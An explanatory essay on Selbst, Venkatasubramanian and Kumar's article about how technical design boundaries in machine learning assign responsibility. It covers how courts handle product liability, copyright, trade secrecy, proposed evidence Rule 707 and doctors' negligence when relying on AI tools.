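# "Deconstructing Design Decisions" by Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar, on courts and machine learning

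## What the article argues and how a design assigns responsibility

*Deconstructing Design Decisions* (2024) is a law review article by Andrew Selbst, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and I. Elizabeth Kumar on how courts should handle machine learning and other technologies. It argues that a technology's design carries hidden claims about what the technology is and who is responsible for its failures, and that courts should examine those claims before relying on them. The argument also covers cases where nobody is suing over the technology itself, such as when a patient sues a doctor who trusted a diagnostic program or a rejected applicant sues an employer that bought a hiring tool.

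Selbst is a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. Venkatasubramanian and Kumar are computer scientists at Brown University, where Kumar was a doctoral candidate when they wrote the article. Selbst's CV gives the citation as volume 85 of the Ohio State Law Journal, page 415, and the University of California's public repository holds a full draft dated 6 September 2023. Kumar, Selbst and Venkatasubramanian (2021) had already presented the project at We Robot, a conference on robotics and law, in September 2021 under the title *The Legal Construction of Black Boxes*. Their abstract states more plainly than the later article that a court can reassign responsibility by studying how the developers defined the system, without necessarily examining its internal workings, which companies often guard as a trade secret.

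The argument runs in five steps:

1. To build anything complicated, engineers decide what counts as part of the technology and what stays outside, with the user or the wider world. The line between the two is the abstraction boundary.
2. That line implies something about fact and something about fault: what the object is, and who answers for which failures.
3. Engineers and product managers draw the line for efficiency, portability (the reuse of one piece of code in many settings) and profit. Legal principle seldom guides them.
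4. Once a technology is familiar, people forget that anybody drew a line.
5. A court that takes the technology as it finds it therefore adopts the designers' view of the object and of who is to blame, without having judged either.

Few would dispute that engineers draw boundaries. Selbst and colleagues also acknowledge that they were not the first to connect design with law. Lawrence Lessig's *Code* (1999) had already described how technical design can do some of what legal rules do, or get around them. Selbst and colleagues add attention to lawsuits in which nobody has questioned the design. Their argument then depends mostly on the step from a boundary in a design to a view about fault, and very small programs help show why anyone would take that step.

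### How abstraction works

In computer science, abstraction means describing a technical component only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, so that people can use it without knowing how it works. The article's simplest example is a program called "square", which takes a whole number x and returns x². One version multiplies x by itself. Another starts from zero and adds |x| (the absolute value of x, which ignores any minus sign) to the total |x| times. Given −3, the first version computes (−3) × (−3) = 9 and the second computes 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. Users of "square" have no reason to care which version is inside, but its developer may care a lot, because the adding version takes a million steps for an input of a million.

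A program's author also doesn't need to know what others will build with it. The adding version of "square" calls a smaller program, "abs", which returns absolute values, and whoever wrote "abs" did not need to know that someone would later use it in "square". Engineers combine components like this into systems far too large for one person to understand in full, and they could hardly build such systems otherwise.

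A coffee maker's design leaves more to argue about than numbers do, because it assigns responsibility. Defining the machine as something that takes in water and beans and produces a cup of coffee creates a named object and a division of labor. The manufacturer is to blame if the heating element fails, and the user is to blame if they pour in foul water. But the designer could have divided responsibility differently. A built-in grinder makes the quality of the grind the manufacturer's problem, while a machine that takes ground coffee leaves it to the user. If the specified input is "filtered water", bad coffee from tap water is the user's fault, but if it is just "water", the manufacturer may be responsible. Even the gap under the spout matters, because it determines which mugs fit. Selbst and colleagues observe that leaving out the grinder is efficient only from the manufacturer's perspective,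 since somebody still has to grind the beans.

Machine learning has the same structure, with more at stake. In supervised learning, the usual way to build a predictive model, a programmer supplies training data, which is a list of examples, each labeled with the right answer. The examples might be emails labeled "spam" or "not spam". The programmer also specifies the kind of function to search for, such as a linear formula or a decision tree (a branching series of questions). The procedure returns a model, a function that labels emails that were not in the training data.

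Scikit-learn, a popular software library for the Python programming language, packages this procedure so that a programmer can swap one learning method for another by changing little more than its name, and train either with the same short command, "fit". The library's developers take responsibility for each method working according to its specification. They leave the programmer responsible for the data, which the library assumes to be correct, and for whether the chosen method suits the problem. The many settings that a programmer could adjust but usually does not fall between these two areas of responsibility. The developers supply default values for them and have written that the defaults should give sensible results. Scikit-learn is therefore a rather favorable example, because its developers have stated part of the division of responsibility explicitly, while most products come with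 no such statement.

The mathematics doesn't determine where these lines go, so developers can include more of the surrounding world within the boundary, and some do. "Deconstructing Design Decisions" cites Sepsis Watch, a tool at Duke University Hospital that ranks patients by their probability of sepsis. Nurses there began opening a patient's record outside the app before phoning the physician, so that they could present the whole case. The developers can now account for that habit when they revise the tool.

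Developers often draw the boundary of a system narrowly, a problem that two of the three authors had worked on earlier. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019), written for computer scientists trying to build fairness into models, describes five traps that such work falls into. The most relevant here is the framing trap, a failure to model the whole system in which someone will later want fairness to hold. The paper's example is a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date. The tool's makers might guarantee that racial disparity stays below some percentage if the court uses their thresholds for low, medium and high risk. But judges follow such scores only some of the time, and may depart from them more often for some kinds of defendant than for others. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to who goes to jail, which is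 what people care about, because that depends on the judge, whom the developers left outside the boundary.

The 2019 paper also explains the engineers' motives better than the law review article does. Computer scientists learn early that code that works everywhere is more useful and elegant than code tied to one place, and a model fitted closely to one court or employer loses that advantage. Often engineers have hardly any motive, since the authors note that abstraction choices can happen implicitly, depending on what data was available. Yeung and Harkens (2023), in *How do "technical" design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools...*, reached a similar conclusion using public law and data science. They examined three criminal justice risk tools and argued that developers' seemingly technical choices made abuse of power more likely and widened the scope of injustice.

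### How the choice disappears

The article relies on Madeleine Akrich to link design to fault. Akrich is a scholar in science and technology studies, the field that examines how social life shapes knowledge and machines. She argued in 1992 that when designers decide what to delegate to a machine and what to leave to people, they build a "geography of responsibilities" into the object. The metaphor works well because a map shows where one territory ends and another begins, and people who use it daily stop thinking of the borders as decisions. Akrich added that users can question and resist this geography, so she did not claim that design alone settles who is responsible.

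This forgetting is called blackboxing, a term from the sociologist Bruno Latour. While a machine is new, people examine it and argue about what it is. Once it works reliably, they attend only to its inputs and outputs and lose sight of the work and disputes behind it. Blackboxing is easy to confuse with abstraction because both end in a black box, but an engineer abstracts on purpose at a particular moment, while blackboxing happens across a whole society over years. Selbst and colleagues expect judges and jurors to take familiar technology as given for the same reason everyone else does. They cite *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a sentencing risk score as it stood.

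Their best illustration is facial recognition. Most people think of it as one technology with many applications. The authors ask the reader to imagine that developers had included the application in the definition from the start. There would then be three products:

| Product | What its designers would plan for |
|---|---|
| Amusement park entry | Face paint, silly hats, sunglasses, partly covered faces |
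| Bank login | A carefully posed face and a strict match, with a PIN to fall back on |
| Border check | A device that frames the face exactly, plus a cross-check against the boarding pass |

The three might or might not share a matching algorithm, and nobody would need the general term "facial recognition". "Deconstructing Design Decisions" supports this with the reverse case. Microsoft Word and Visual Studio Code, a program for writing software, both let a person type, format, spell-check and print text, but people regard them as different technologies because each was introduced for a different use.

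A flaw in the shared algorithm would show up at the park, the bank and the border alike, but what counts as a failure depends on how the product is described. Suppose the gate rejects a child in face paint. If the park bought "facial recognition", the child is an unusual input that the park should have anticipated, but if it bought "amusement park entry", the product is defective. The code could be identical in both cases, so a court that starts from the vendor's name for the product has already partly decided who is responsible.

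### Claims that nobody meant to make

Selbst and colleagues hold that a coffee maker's claim comes from its technical arrangement, whatever the people behind it intended. The design can therefore make a claim about tap water even if the developer never thought about it. "Claim" is still an odd word for this, since people are the ones who make claims. As minor support, they mention affordances, the actions that an object allows and that its form suggests. A door handle suggests pulling and a flat metal plate suggests pushing, whatever the designer had in mind.

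Read that way, the reply works, but it establishes less than the word "claim" suggests. One can infer from a machine's form what users will expect of it, and so what they could have foreseen. Concluding that the maker *ought* to pay when the expectation fails also requires a legal rule. Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar would probably not mind this correction, since they want courts to keep the job of applying that rule. On the weaker reading, a design supplies a default answer about fault, and the danger is that a court adopts it without examining it.

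Intention may soon matter even less, because analysts now hand some of the design work to language models. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) examined how well these models set up prediction problems for high-stakes decisions. Without guidance in the prompt, they did not reliably account for decision dependency (roughly, the way recorded outcomes depend on decisions people made along the way). Some responses mentioned the problem but did not address it in the code. If an analyst accepts such code without careful review, the resulting tool has a boundary that no person chose. A court could still establish what the tool leaves out and what the alternatives were. It would have more trouble establishing why the tool was designed that way, since the article assumes that litigants can ask the designers what they were thinking.

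Manuals and contracts raise another difficulty, because a court might not need to infer responsibility from the design if a document already assigns it. The article treats documentation as one of the things that fix the boundary. When a vendor states the conditions under which its software works, it narrows the permitted input and makes the user responsible for meeting those conditions. This is in tension with the article's position that the claims come from the arrangement and do not depend on anyone's statements. The most likely reconciliation is that published specifications reach the user as part of the product, whereas a designer's private intentions never do.

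Contracts deserve more suspicion. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the consumer terms of six AI services (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT) as they stood on 6 November 2025, from the standpoint of a consumer in the European Union. Two annotators answered the same 59 questions about each set of terms. All six providers made users solely responsible for keeping outputs within the provider's rules and disclaimed any assurance of quality. None clearly described what the service does. A user of "square" can ignore how it works inside because the developer takes responsibility for the result. Users of these AI services can't see how they work inside, and the providers don't guarantee the results. The terms therefore make users responsible without giving the specification that would justify doing so.

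A contract also binds only the people who accept it, and the patient or job applicant in the article's cases did not accept one. A provider's allocation of blame is also not always legally effective. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) discusses the providers' terms alongside a case in which a company was held responsible for what its chatbot wrote because it had presented the chatbot on its web page as an assistant for users. In that case, how the company presented the tool mattered more than any general practice of leaving responsibility for outputs to the user.

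"Deconstructing Design Decisions" deliberately leaves "technology" undefined. Pencils are a technology and so, on some accounts, is the corporation, yet no judge needs urging to look closely at either. Selbst and colleagues say roughly that they mean the products of the technology industry. They concede that this is imprecise but argue that the imprecision does no harm, because the article asks for nothing new where courts already examine a technology properly. This holds up as advice to judges, but it is close to circular as a prediction about how they behave, because any technology that courts do examine is excluded from the thesis by definition. Testing whether courts overlook design would require a way to identify the relevant technologies that does not depend on how courts treat them.

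### Models that accept almost any input

Every example so far has a boundary that somebody could write down. General-purpose language models are harder to define this way, because they accept almost any text, and often images and sound, and nobody built them for a particular job. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) examines this difference. Venkatasubramanian is also a co-author, as are Jennifer Wang of Stanford and Solon Barocas of Microsoft Research.

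A task-specific model is built for a particular task and trained on examples of it, so an evaluator can hold back some of the labeled examples and count how many the model gets right. A general-purpose language model learns mostly by filling in words that its developers have hidden in passages of text. This builds an internal representation of language that is useful for many other tasks, from writing children's stories to drafting legal documents. The model's design specifies no input, like "filtered water", that a user could get wrong. Wang and colleagues conclude that the framing trap is "largely unavoidable" for anyone who evaluates the model by itself, because the people and institutions around it differ with every use.

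The bare model may have no meaningful boundary, but the product that reached the injured person usually does, because somebody chose its audience, wrote its standing instructions, and decided on filters and warnings. A court would therefore mostly look at the product. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) similarly divides responsibility by layer. The developer answers for the model's basic capabilities and known failure modes, the company that deploys it for the application, the safeguards and the promises made to users, and the user for specific prompts and deliberate misuse. Blame can move between layers. In one of the paper's examples, it shifts from the model's developer toward a designer who removed the chat interface's memory between turns and released it without safeguards. This scheme follows intention, which Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar set aside, but the relevant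 evidence overlaps, since warnings and alternative designs can shift responsibility in both approaches.

Layers help only while they stay separate, and often they do not. Under American product liability law, a supplier of a part is responsible for harm from the finished product if the part itself was defective, if building it in made it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial role in building it in. Applying this rule depends on being able to tell the part from the whole. When a company fine-tunes a language model, which means training it further on its own data, it changes the part itself, and Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can then cleanly separate each party's contribution. Courts would have to reconstruct what each party modified and connect those changes to the harm. This is deconstruction in the full sense of the 2024 article, and Wang and colleagues expect it to make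 lawsuits longer and more expensive. Legislators can spare courts some of this work by specifying when responsibility shifts. Under the European Union's AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a system, or changes its purpose, takes on the legal duties of a provider.

The developers of the underlying models can make a strong argument from foreseeability, the principle that people are generally liable only for harms they could have anticipated. Telephone makers, for example, are not liable for crimes that people plan by phone. Wang and colleagues take this argument seriously but still don't exempt the developers, because they keep control over the core of the system and are so few that everyone downstream depends on them. The reasoning about coffee makers suggests another reason not to exempt them. Releasing a model with no fixed task is also a choice of boundary, and it is convenient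 for the developer because whoever builds on the model has to decide what it is fit for.

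## Whether courts are able to examine technical design

Most judges are generalists, and some openly dislike technical material. During the Supreme Court's 2017 argument in *Gill v. Whitford*, a partisan gerrymandering case, Chief Justice John Roberts dismissed the mathematics showing how skewed a district map was as "sociological gobbledygook". An obvious objection to asking such judges to work out how a machine learning model could have been built differently is that they would do it badly. Lawyers call this a question of institutional competence, meaning whether a court is the right body to resolve a problem that needs resolving.

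Selbst and colleagues reply first that courts have no choice. They would prefer legislatures and agencies to do most of the regulating, but lawsuits reach the courts anyway, and a judge who ignores a design still adopts the view of responsibility that comes with it. Specialized technology courts wouldn't help much, because nearly every kind of case involves technology, so those courts would end up hearing nearly everything. Their second reply is that courts already examine design wherever the law plainly requires it. They conclude that courts that fail to do so elsewhere usually haven't noticed that the design matters.

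The first reply shows only that courts must reach a decision. They can always do that without understanding the machine, because the rules on burden of proof determine who loses when the evidence is unclear. The argument that courts are competent to examine technical design therefore depends on the second reply, and on how well its examples apply to other kinds of lawsuit.

### Design defects and *Rider*

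The best examples of courts examining technical design come from product liability, the law on harm from defective products. A product has a design defect if its plan was not reasonably safe, even if the factory followed that plan exactly. Most states use a risk-utility test, which weighs the product's dangers against its benefits. In 2010 South Carolina's highest court found that 35 of the 46 states that recognized strict product liability used some form of this test.

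The most important factor is usually whether the maker had a reasonable alternative design, meaning one that was feasible and safer. Roughly, the injured person has to show that the alternative would have prevented enough harm to outweigh its added expense and any lost usefulness. The Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, requires this proof. Some state courts have refused to require it but still give the factor a lot of weight.

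*Rider v. Township of Freehold*, a New Jersey case, shows how this works. Rider died when his BMW hit a utility pole and the pole broke into the passenger compartment. The claim against BMW was that the car's structure gave too little protection, and a jury awarded just under $7 million. BMW asked the trial judge to set the verdict aside, lost, and appealed. The appellate opinion of 2008 goes through the structure piece by piece:

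- The front and rear subframes did not connect, which left a gap that the pole could come through.
- The floor pan was thin sheet metal that offered little resistance.
- The rocker sections, which run along the lower edges of the car, were too weak to make up for the gap.

The plaintiff's experts said that these parts together failed to form a protective cage, and they described designs that would have formed one. The judge and jury had to decide whether those designs were practical and whether the lack of them contributed substantially to the death, but they didn't have to invent an alternative themselves. Selbst and colleagues want courts to take on essentially the same task for machine learning.

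Product law also lets courts avoid the comparison. New Jersey's model jury instructions (*Charge 5.40D-3*) include a consumer expectations test for obvious defects, such as a bicycle whose brakes don't hold when a rider would reasonably expect them to. Consumer expectations can also protect manufacturers. In *Berkoski v. Honda* (2025), a New Jersey appeals court rejected a claim that a car was defective because it had no lane-departure warning or lane-keeping assistance. According to the law firm Connell Foley, the court reasoned that these systems were optional in 2016 and that ordinary drivers understand the risk of leaving their lane. Under the state's statute, a maker is not liable for an inherent danger that ordinary users would recognize. The court could therefore resolve the claim without deciding whether the safer car was worth its cost.

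### When the whole category is the problem

Category liability is the theory that an entire type of product is defective. The Third Restatement gives the example of someone who is hurt in a crash and argues that their convertible was defective because a car with a solid roof would have protected them better. The Restatement rejects the theory because a car with a fixed roof isn't an alternative design for a convertible, though some courts disagree.

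The dispute over the car's roof depends on how the court defines the product. If the product is an "automobile", a fixed roof is a feasible and safer design. If it is a "convertible", the court compares the car only with other convertibles, and the claim fails. The choice between "facial recognition" and "amusement park entry" raises the same problem.

Selbst and colleagues count the debate as evidence that courts engage with abstraction boundaries, but it is weaker evidence than *Rider*. They cite Alexander Lemann, a law professor who found that plaintiffs do better when the feature they challenge is inconspicuous and when removing it would hardly change the product's cost or function. Courts and commentators have treated convertibles, cigarettes, handguns and above-ground pools as categories. Nobody treats airbags inflated with a particular gas as a category, so a plaintiff can challenge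 the choice of gas. The categories seem to follow what buyers notice and have a name for. If so, courts often adopt the market's categories, which is close to the habit that the article criticizes.

### One antenna or ten thousand

Copyright law provides an unusually clear example of a dispute over a boundary. In 1984 the Supreme Court allowed people to record television at home for private viewing. In 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a recorder that worked much the same way for the customer but stored each recording on Cablevision's server until the customer requested it. Copyright owners argued that sending the recording was a public performance that required their permission. A federal appeals court ruled for Cablevision in 2008. It reasoned that the customer made the copy by pressing the button, and that the performance was private because each transmission went to one customer.

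A company called Aereo then built a service around that ruling. It put thousands of dime-sized antennas on circuit boards. When a customer wanted to watch a broadcast program, Aereo assigned them one antenna, tuned it to the channel and sent them the signal over the internet. A thousand people watching the same program used a thousand antennas.

The television networks sued, and both sides described the equipment accurately. The networks treated the whole board of 10,000 antennas as one system that took in a broadcast and sent out thousands of transmissions, as a cable company does. Congress had changed the law in 1976 so that cable companies would need a license for this. Aereo treated each antenna as a separate system that received a signal and passed it to one viewer, which made the other 9,999 as irrelevant to that viewer as the antennas on the neighbors' roofs.

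The lower courts disagreed about the result, but they all analyzed the design. In the related *BarryDriller* case, a federal court in California ruled for the networks after considering why the system as a whole was more like a broadcast than a set of private transmissions. The Supreme Court also ruled for the networks in 2014, but the majority treated the engineering as a behind-the-scenes matter that did not distinguish Aereo from cable. Selbst and colleagues criticize this as a refusal to examine the design, although they admit it is a close call whether the justices refused or simply adopted the networks' boundary. Some later courts have taken *Aereo* to mean that copyright cases should treat technology as its end user sees it, without considering how it works.

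The majority in *Aereo* had good reason to be wary of examining technical design. If liability depended on it, companies could escape a statute by changing their designs. But asking why Aereo used so many tiny antennas would have helped the networks, because the company chose that design largely for legal reasons. The Court could therefore have reached the same result with a better justification.

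*Aereo* fits the article's diagnosis poorly. The parties argued about little except the design, so the justices can't have overlooked it. They looked at the purpose of the statute and decided that the design was irrelevant. Judges may therefore need a legal rule that gives them a reason to examine design, as well as a reminder that it matters.

Courts examine technical design in software copyright cases. *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992) established a test for claims that someone copied a program's structure but not its exact code. The court first breaks the program into levels, from its general purpose down to the code. It then filters out whatever copyright doesn't protect, such as elements dictated by efficiency, compatibility or standard practice, and anything in the public domain. Finally, it compares what is left with the other program. A judge therefore has to retrace the programmer's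 choices and ask what else the programmer could have written. This is close to deconstructing a design, although it concerns how programmers wrote the code within a boundary more than where they put the boundary. The trial judge in *Altai* had help from a court-appointed expert, who was a computer scientist.

In *Star Athletica v. Varsity Brands* (2017), however, the Supreme Court reduced the need for judges to examine design. The case concerned the stripes and chevrons on cheerleading uniforms. Copyright covers the artistic features of useful objects, and lower courts had used as many as nine tests to separate art from function. Most required a judge to understand what the object was for and how its design served that purpose. The Supreme Court replaced them with a test that depends mainly on whether one can imagine the feature as a work of art apart from the object. A judge can apply it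 without knowing much about how the object works.

### Why other lawsuits may be harder

"Deconstructing Design Decisions" leaves patent law out of its main evidence, although courts examine technology most often in patent cases. It does so because Congress sends nearly all patent appeals to one specialized court, partly out of concern that generalist judges were deciding them poorly. That is a fair reason not to use patent cases to show what generalist judges can do, but it is also evidence for the objection that they cannot examine technical design well.

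James Henderson, a law professor, made the classic version of the objection in a 1973 *Columbia Law Review* article on the limits of adjudication. He accepted that courts could deal with a manufacturer's inadvertent mistakes by comparing the product with what the manufacturer had intended. He thought deliberate design choices were much harder to judge because they are polycentric, meaning that each choice affects many others and can't be settled separately. Stiffening a car's floor, for example, adds weight, which affects braking, fuel use and price. A trial tends to focus on the feature that would have saved one person, while the engineers had to design for every driver and every kind of crash.

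Henderson later helped write the Third Restatement, including its requirement of a reasonable alternative design. That requirement partly answers the earlier worry because it leaves most of the designing to experts, and a jury can compare two worked-out designs more easily than it can decide how to build a car.

Machine learning makes Henderson's problem worse because retraining a model to avoid one error can change its results for many other people, so its parts are at least as interdependent as a car's. But an alternative design is often easier to test. An expert can often run the old model and the alternative on the same past cases and count the errors, which costs less than crash-testing cars. The expert needs the model, suitable data and funding to do this.

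In the cases that interest Selbst and colleagues most, the developer may not be a defendant, and too little money may be at stake to justify hiring experts. In *Rider*, the manufacturer was a defendant with engineers and records, and the millions of dollars at stake justified the cost of experts. A patient who sues only a doctor faces someone who may know nothing about how the software was built. The patient can still seek documents and testimony from the developer, but that costs money and invites a fight over confidentiality. In a student note, Butler proposes a federal agency that would send scientific advisers to courts to explain machine evidence, which would help litigants who can't hire their own.

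Trade secrecy has been a particular obstacle in criminal cases. Selbst and colleagues rely on Rebecca Wexler, a legal scholar who described courts that accepted developers' claims of secrecy without testing them in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018). In 2015 a California appeals court ruled that a defendant, Martell Chubbs, could not have the source code of DNA-analysis software because he had not shown that it was relevant and necessary to his case. Courts in Florida (2008) and Arizona (2009) had refused to order disclosure of the code for breath-test machines on similar grounds.

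These rulings support the article's diagnosis fairly well. The judges were unconvinced that the code mattered, and did not say it would be too hard to understand. But a defendant can hardly show which part of a program is faulty before an expert has seen it, so arguing that design matters won't always secure access. In civil cases, judges often handle the same problem with protective orders, which let the other side's lawyers and experts see a secret but forbid them to share it.

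Courts also need source code less than it might seem, because a product's manual and sales material often show where its boundary lies. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle when the question is whether an alternative would have worked better, since someone then has to test it.

### Asking for explanations instead

A model can be a black box because its designers conceal how it works or because it is too complex for people to understand. Garrett and Rudin (2024) draw this distinction in *The Right to a Glass Box*, which is about criminal justice, where both kinds of model are in use. Disclosure can solve the problem of secrecy but may do little to make a complex model understandable.

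Deeks (2019), in *Judicial Demand for Explainable AI*, proposes that judges demand explanations of how algorithms reach their outputs. By doing so case by case, they would shape what counts as an adequate explanation in each area of law and give developers a reason to build systems that can supply one. This requires less of judges than designing a standard in advance, and it suits the way courts usually make law.

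But an explanation of an output can leave the boundary unexamined. When the park gate rejects a child in face paint, a good explanation might show that the match failed because of the painted cheeks, but it wouldn't establish whether the vendor should have planned for face paint or whether the park should have kept a member of staff at the gate. Deeks's approach is most useful when the dispute is about why the system treated one person as it did. To decide who should have prevented the error, a court also needs the history of the design.

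Selbst and colleagues want courts to have a regular set of questions for examining technical design. CSET's *AI for Judges*, from a research center at Georgetown University, has a related aim and describes what courts need to know about AI when they decide whether to admit evidence, protect constitutional rights or use AI themselves. The product and copyright cases suggest some questions that a short list about design might include. What inputs did the developers assume, and what did they leave to the user? Which alternatives did they consider, and why did they reject them? What would the best alternative have cost, and whom would it have helped or harmed? Lawyers could ask a developer these questions without knowing how to program.

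### Chatbots as defective products

Lawsuits against chatbot companies have started to test whether product liability law works for language models. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbot app, and Google in a Florida federal court after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the defendants argued, among other things, that the app was not a product and that the chatbot's words were protected speech.

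In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to continue. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, such as the failure to confirm users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction let the court examine the app's design without having to judge its conversations, even though the defendants wanted the court to see mainly speech.

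The ruling does not show much about whether a court could have fully examined the app's design. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so nobody had to prove that a safer app was feasible. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. Because of the settlement, experts in *Garcia* did not argue before a jury, as they did in *Rider*, about what the designers should have built.

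At trial, the court would also have had to distinguish an alternative design from a different product, as in the convertible problem. Age checks look like an alternative design, since a chatbot with age checks is still the same sort of product. A claim that the app should never have imitated a friend or lover is harder to win, because the company can reply that a companion chatbot without companionship is a different product. The court would have had to decide whether to accept "companion chatbot" as a product category.

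### Proposed Rule 707

The federal courts have also considered a rule for AI output that a party offers as evidence. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, expert testimony must help the jury or judge, rest on sufficient facts, use reliable methods and apply them reliably. Those requirements cover an expert who uses AI to reach a conclusion. It is less clear that they apply when a party presents the output through a witness who only ran the system. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who pressed the button on a facial recognition system and has no idea how it works. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to output presented this way.

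The committee published the proposal for comment in August 2025. It held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Williams (2026), in *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, reports that the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed a speculative future need. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

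In May 2026 the committee recommended no action for now and revised the draft. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, for which some commenters had suggested unbiased validation tests. The party offering the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. The committee planned further study, including a mini-conference in the fall. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

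The draft rule takes a middle position on judges' technical competence. The committee worried that a program's unreliability could be hard to detect, but it trusted judges to assess reliability with an expert's help. Its explanatory note lists "function creep", the use of a system for purposes its makers did not intend, which is a question about the boundary of the system's intended use. But a judge applying the rule would decide only whether the output is reliable enough for a jury to hear, not whether the developers should have built something else.

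The rule would also miss many of the cases that Selbst and colleagues have in mind. When a doctor consults a program and then treats a patient, the program's output usually enters the lawsuit as part of what happened. Nobody has to offer it as an expert opinion on whether the patient was ill, so the judge may never have reason to ask how the program works.

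## When a doctor or a judge relies on a model's output

A doctor who follows a diagnostic program and a judge who reads a risk score before sentencing someone both act on results from somebody else's software, and they usually cannot check those results. If the results are wrong, a court may have to decide what the doctor or judge should have known about the tool before relying on it.

### A missed tumor

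For doctors, the question comes up in negligence law, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. An article in Lawfare applies this rule to AI, so that a user is at fault for carelessly using a system that someone else trained. Doctors clearly owe their patients a duty of care, so the dispute is mostly about whether they breached it, which depends heavily on what they could have foreseen.

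Selbst and colleagues imagine image-recognition software that helps diagnose cancer. It rates a malignant tumor as probably harmless, the doctor follows its recommendation, and the patient dies after a delay in treatment. The patient's estate sues the doctor. To keep the negligence claim separate, they leave the manufacturer out, though they admit a real plaintiff would sue it too if there were any doubt about who was responsible. They also assume the software is accurate enough to make using it reasonable. If it isn't, the case is easier, and the hospital may be more to blame than the doctor.

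In the extreme version, the doctor learns only how to operate the software and that it is more accurate than doctors on average. She then has no good reason to overrule it, because her only basis for doing so is her own training, which she has heard is less reliable. A court that accepts this description of the software could hardly find her negligent, except for a blatant error such as ignoring a tumor visible to the naked eye.

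In the more realistic version, the developers trained and tested the model on evenly lit images, but the hospital took its picture with a bright light in the room. A test score predicts later performance only if the later images resemble the test images. Under different lighting, the patterns the model learned may no longer be related to cancer.

Whether the doctor misused the tool depends on how the developers defined its input. If they defined it as "uniformly lit images", the user was responsible for lighting, and a doctor who submitted a picture with glare used the tool outside its specification. If they defined it as "images", she had no reason to suspect that lighting mattered, and the developers should have trained on more varied pictures or corrected the lighting in software. The developers may have chosen the broader definition to make the tool easier to sell, or they may never have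 thought about lighting.

Selbst and colleagues want the court to hear expert evidence about how the developers built the tool, and then decide what the hospital should have done. Perhaps it should have run its own tests, or at least checked for peer-reviewed ones. They don't conclude that the doctor should win whenever the input was "images". A court might find that diagnostic AI is new and unpredictable enough for doctors to expect some errors, even if nobody could have named this one. Or it might hold that neither side could have foreseen the problem, so neither is at fault.

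The narrower definition also protects patients less than it seems to. A specification in a manual helps only if the person holding the camera knows about it, and only the hospital's purchasing department may have read it. In that case the hospital looks more careless than the doctor.

Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar acknowledge that medical malpractice is an awkward example for another reason. Expert testimony about professional practice traditionally sets the standard of care for doctors, so a judge or jury may have little room to assess the software's boundary independently. But a survey they cite found that almost half the states had moved to an ordinary reasonable-care standard by 2009, and they think their analysis also applies to investment advice, data security and partly automated driving.

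### Who could have fixed the lighting more cheaply

One way to assign responsibility is to ask who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, whom lawyers call the least-cost avoider. Selbst and colleagues suggest that the least-cost avoider could be the hospital, if taking better pictures costs less than preparing the software for every kind of light.

Whether the hospitals or the developer can fix the problem more cheaply can depend on how many hospitals use the software. Suppose, using invented figures, that better lighting costs each hospital $50,000 and retraining the model costs the developer $400,000. If one hospital uses the software, lighting is the cheaper fix. If fifty use it, lighting costs $2.5 million in total, so retraining is cheaper. The two costs are equal at eight hospitals.

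A court hearing one patient's lawsuit can easily miss that the developer could prevent the harm for less than all the hospitals combined. Fifty courts could each compare a hospital's $50,000 cost with the developer's $400,000, blame the hospital, and together push hospitals into spending $2.1 million more than necessary. To avoid that, a court would need to know how many hospitals use the software. If the developer isn't a defendant, identifying it as the least-cost avoider helps the doctor's defense but gets the patient's family no money.

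### Errors that better documentation wouldn't reveal

In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) was more pessimistic about negligence law. He distinguished tools that copy human abilities from tools meant to exceed them. Anyone can check whether a vision system has correctly labeled a bus. But a diagnostic model is valuable partly because it finds patterns that doctors can't see, so doctors often can't tell its mistakes from its successes until the patient is harmed.

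Selbst argued that this leaves courts with an all-or-nothing choice. If it was reasonable to adopt the tool, a court can't fairly call the doctor careless for missing an error that no human could detect. Holding her liable anyway would be strict liability, or liability without fault.

He gave the example of a hospital that uses AI to cut its misdiagnosis rate for cancer screenings from 10% to 5%. Because machines make different mistakes from people, the patients still misdiagnosed may be almost entirely people whom a doctor would have diagnosed correctly. The hospital has done the right thing overall, but the patients it now harms cannot successfully sue anyone for negligence.

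The lighting example understates this problem, because the error becomes foreseeable once someone mentions lighting. Selbst had already discussed a similar case. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) built a model of pneumonia risk whose workings people could read, and found that it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. The pattern was real, probably because asthma patients noticed symptoms early and got emergency treatment, but a doctor could see that treating them as low-risk would be dangerous. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer instead, doctors wouldn't have known what to make of it.

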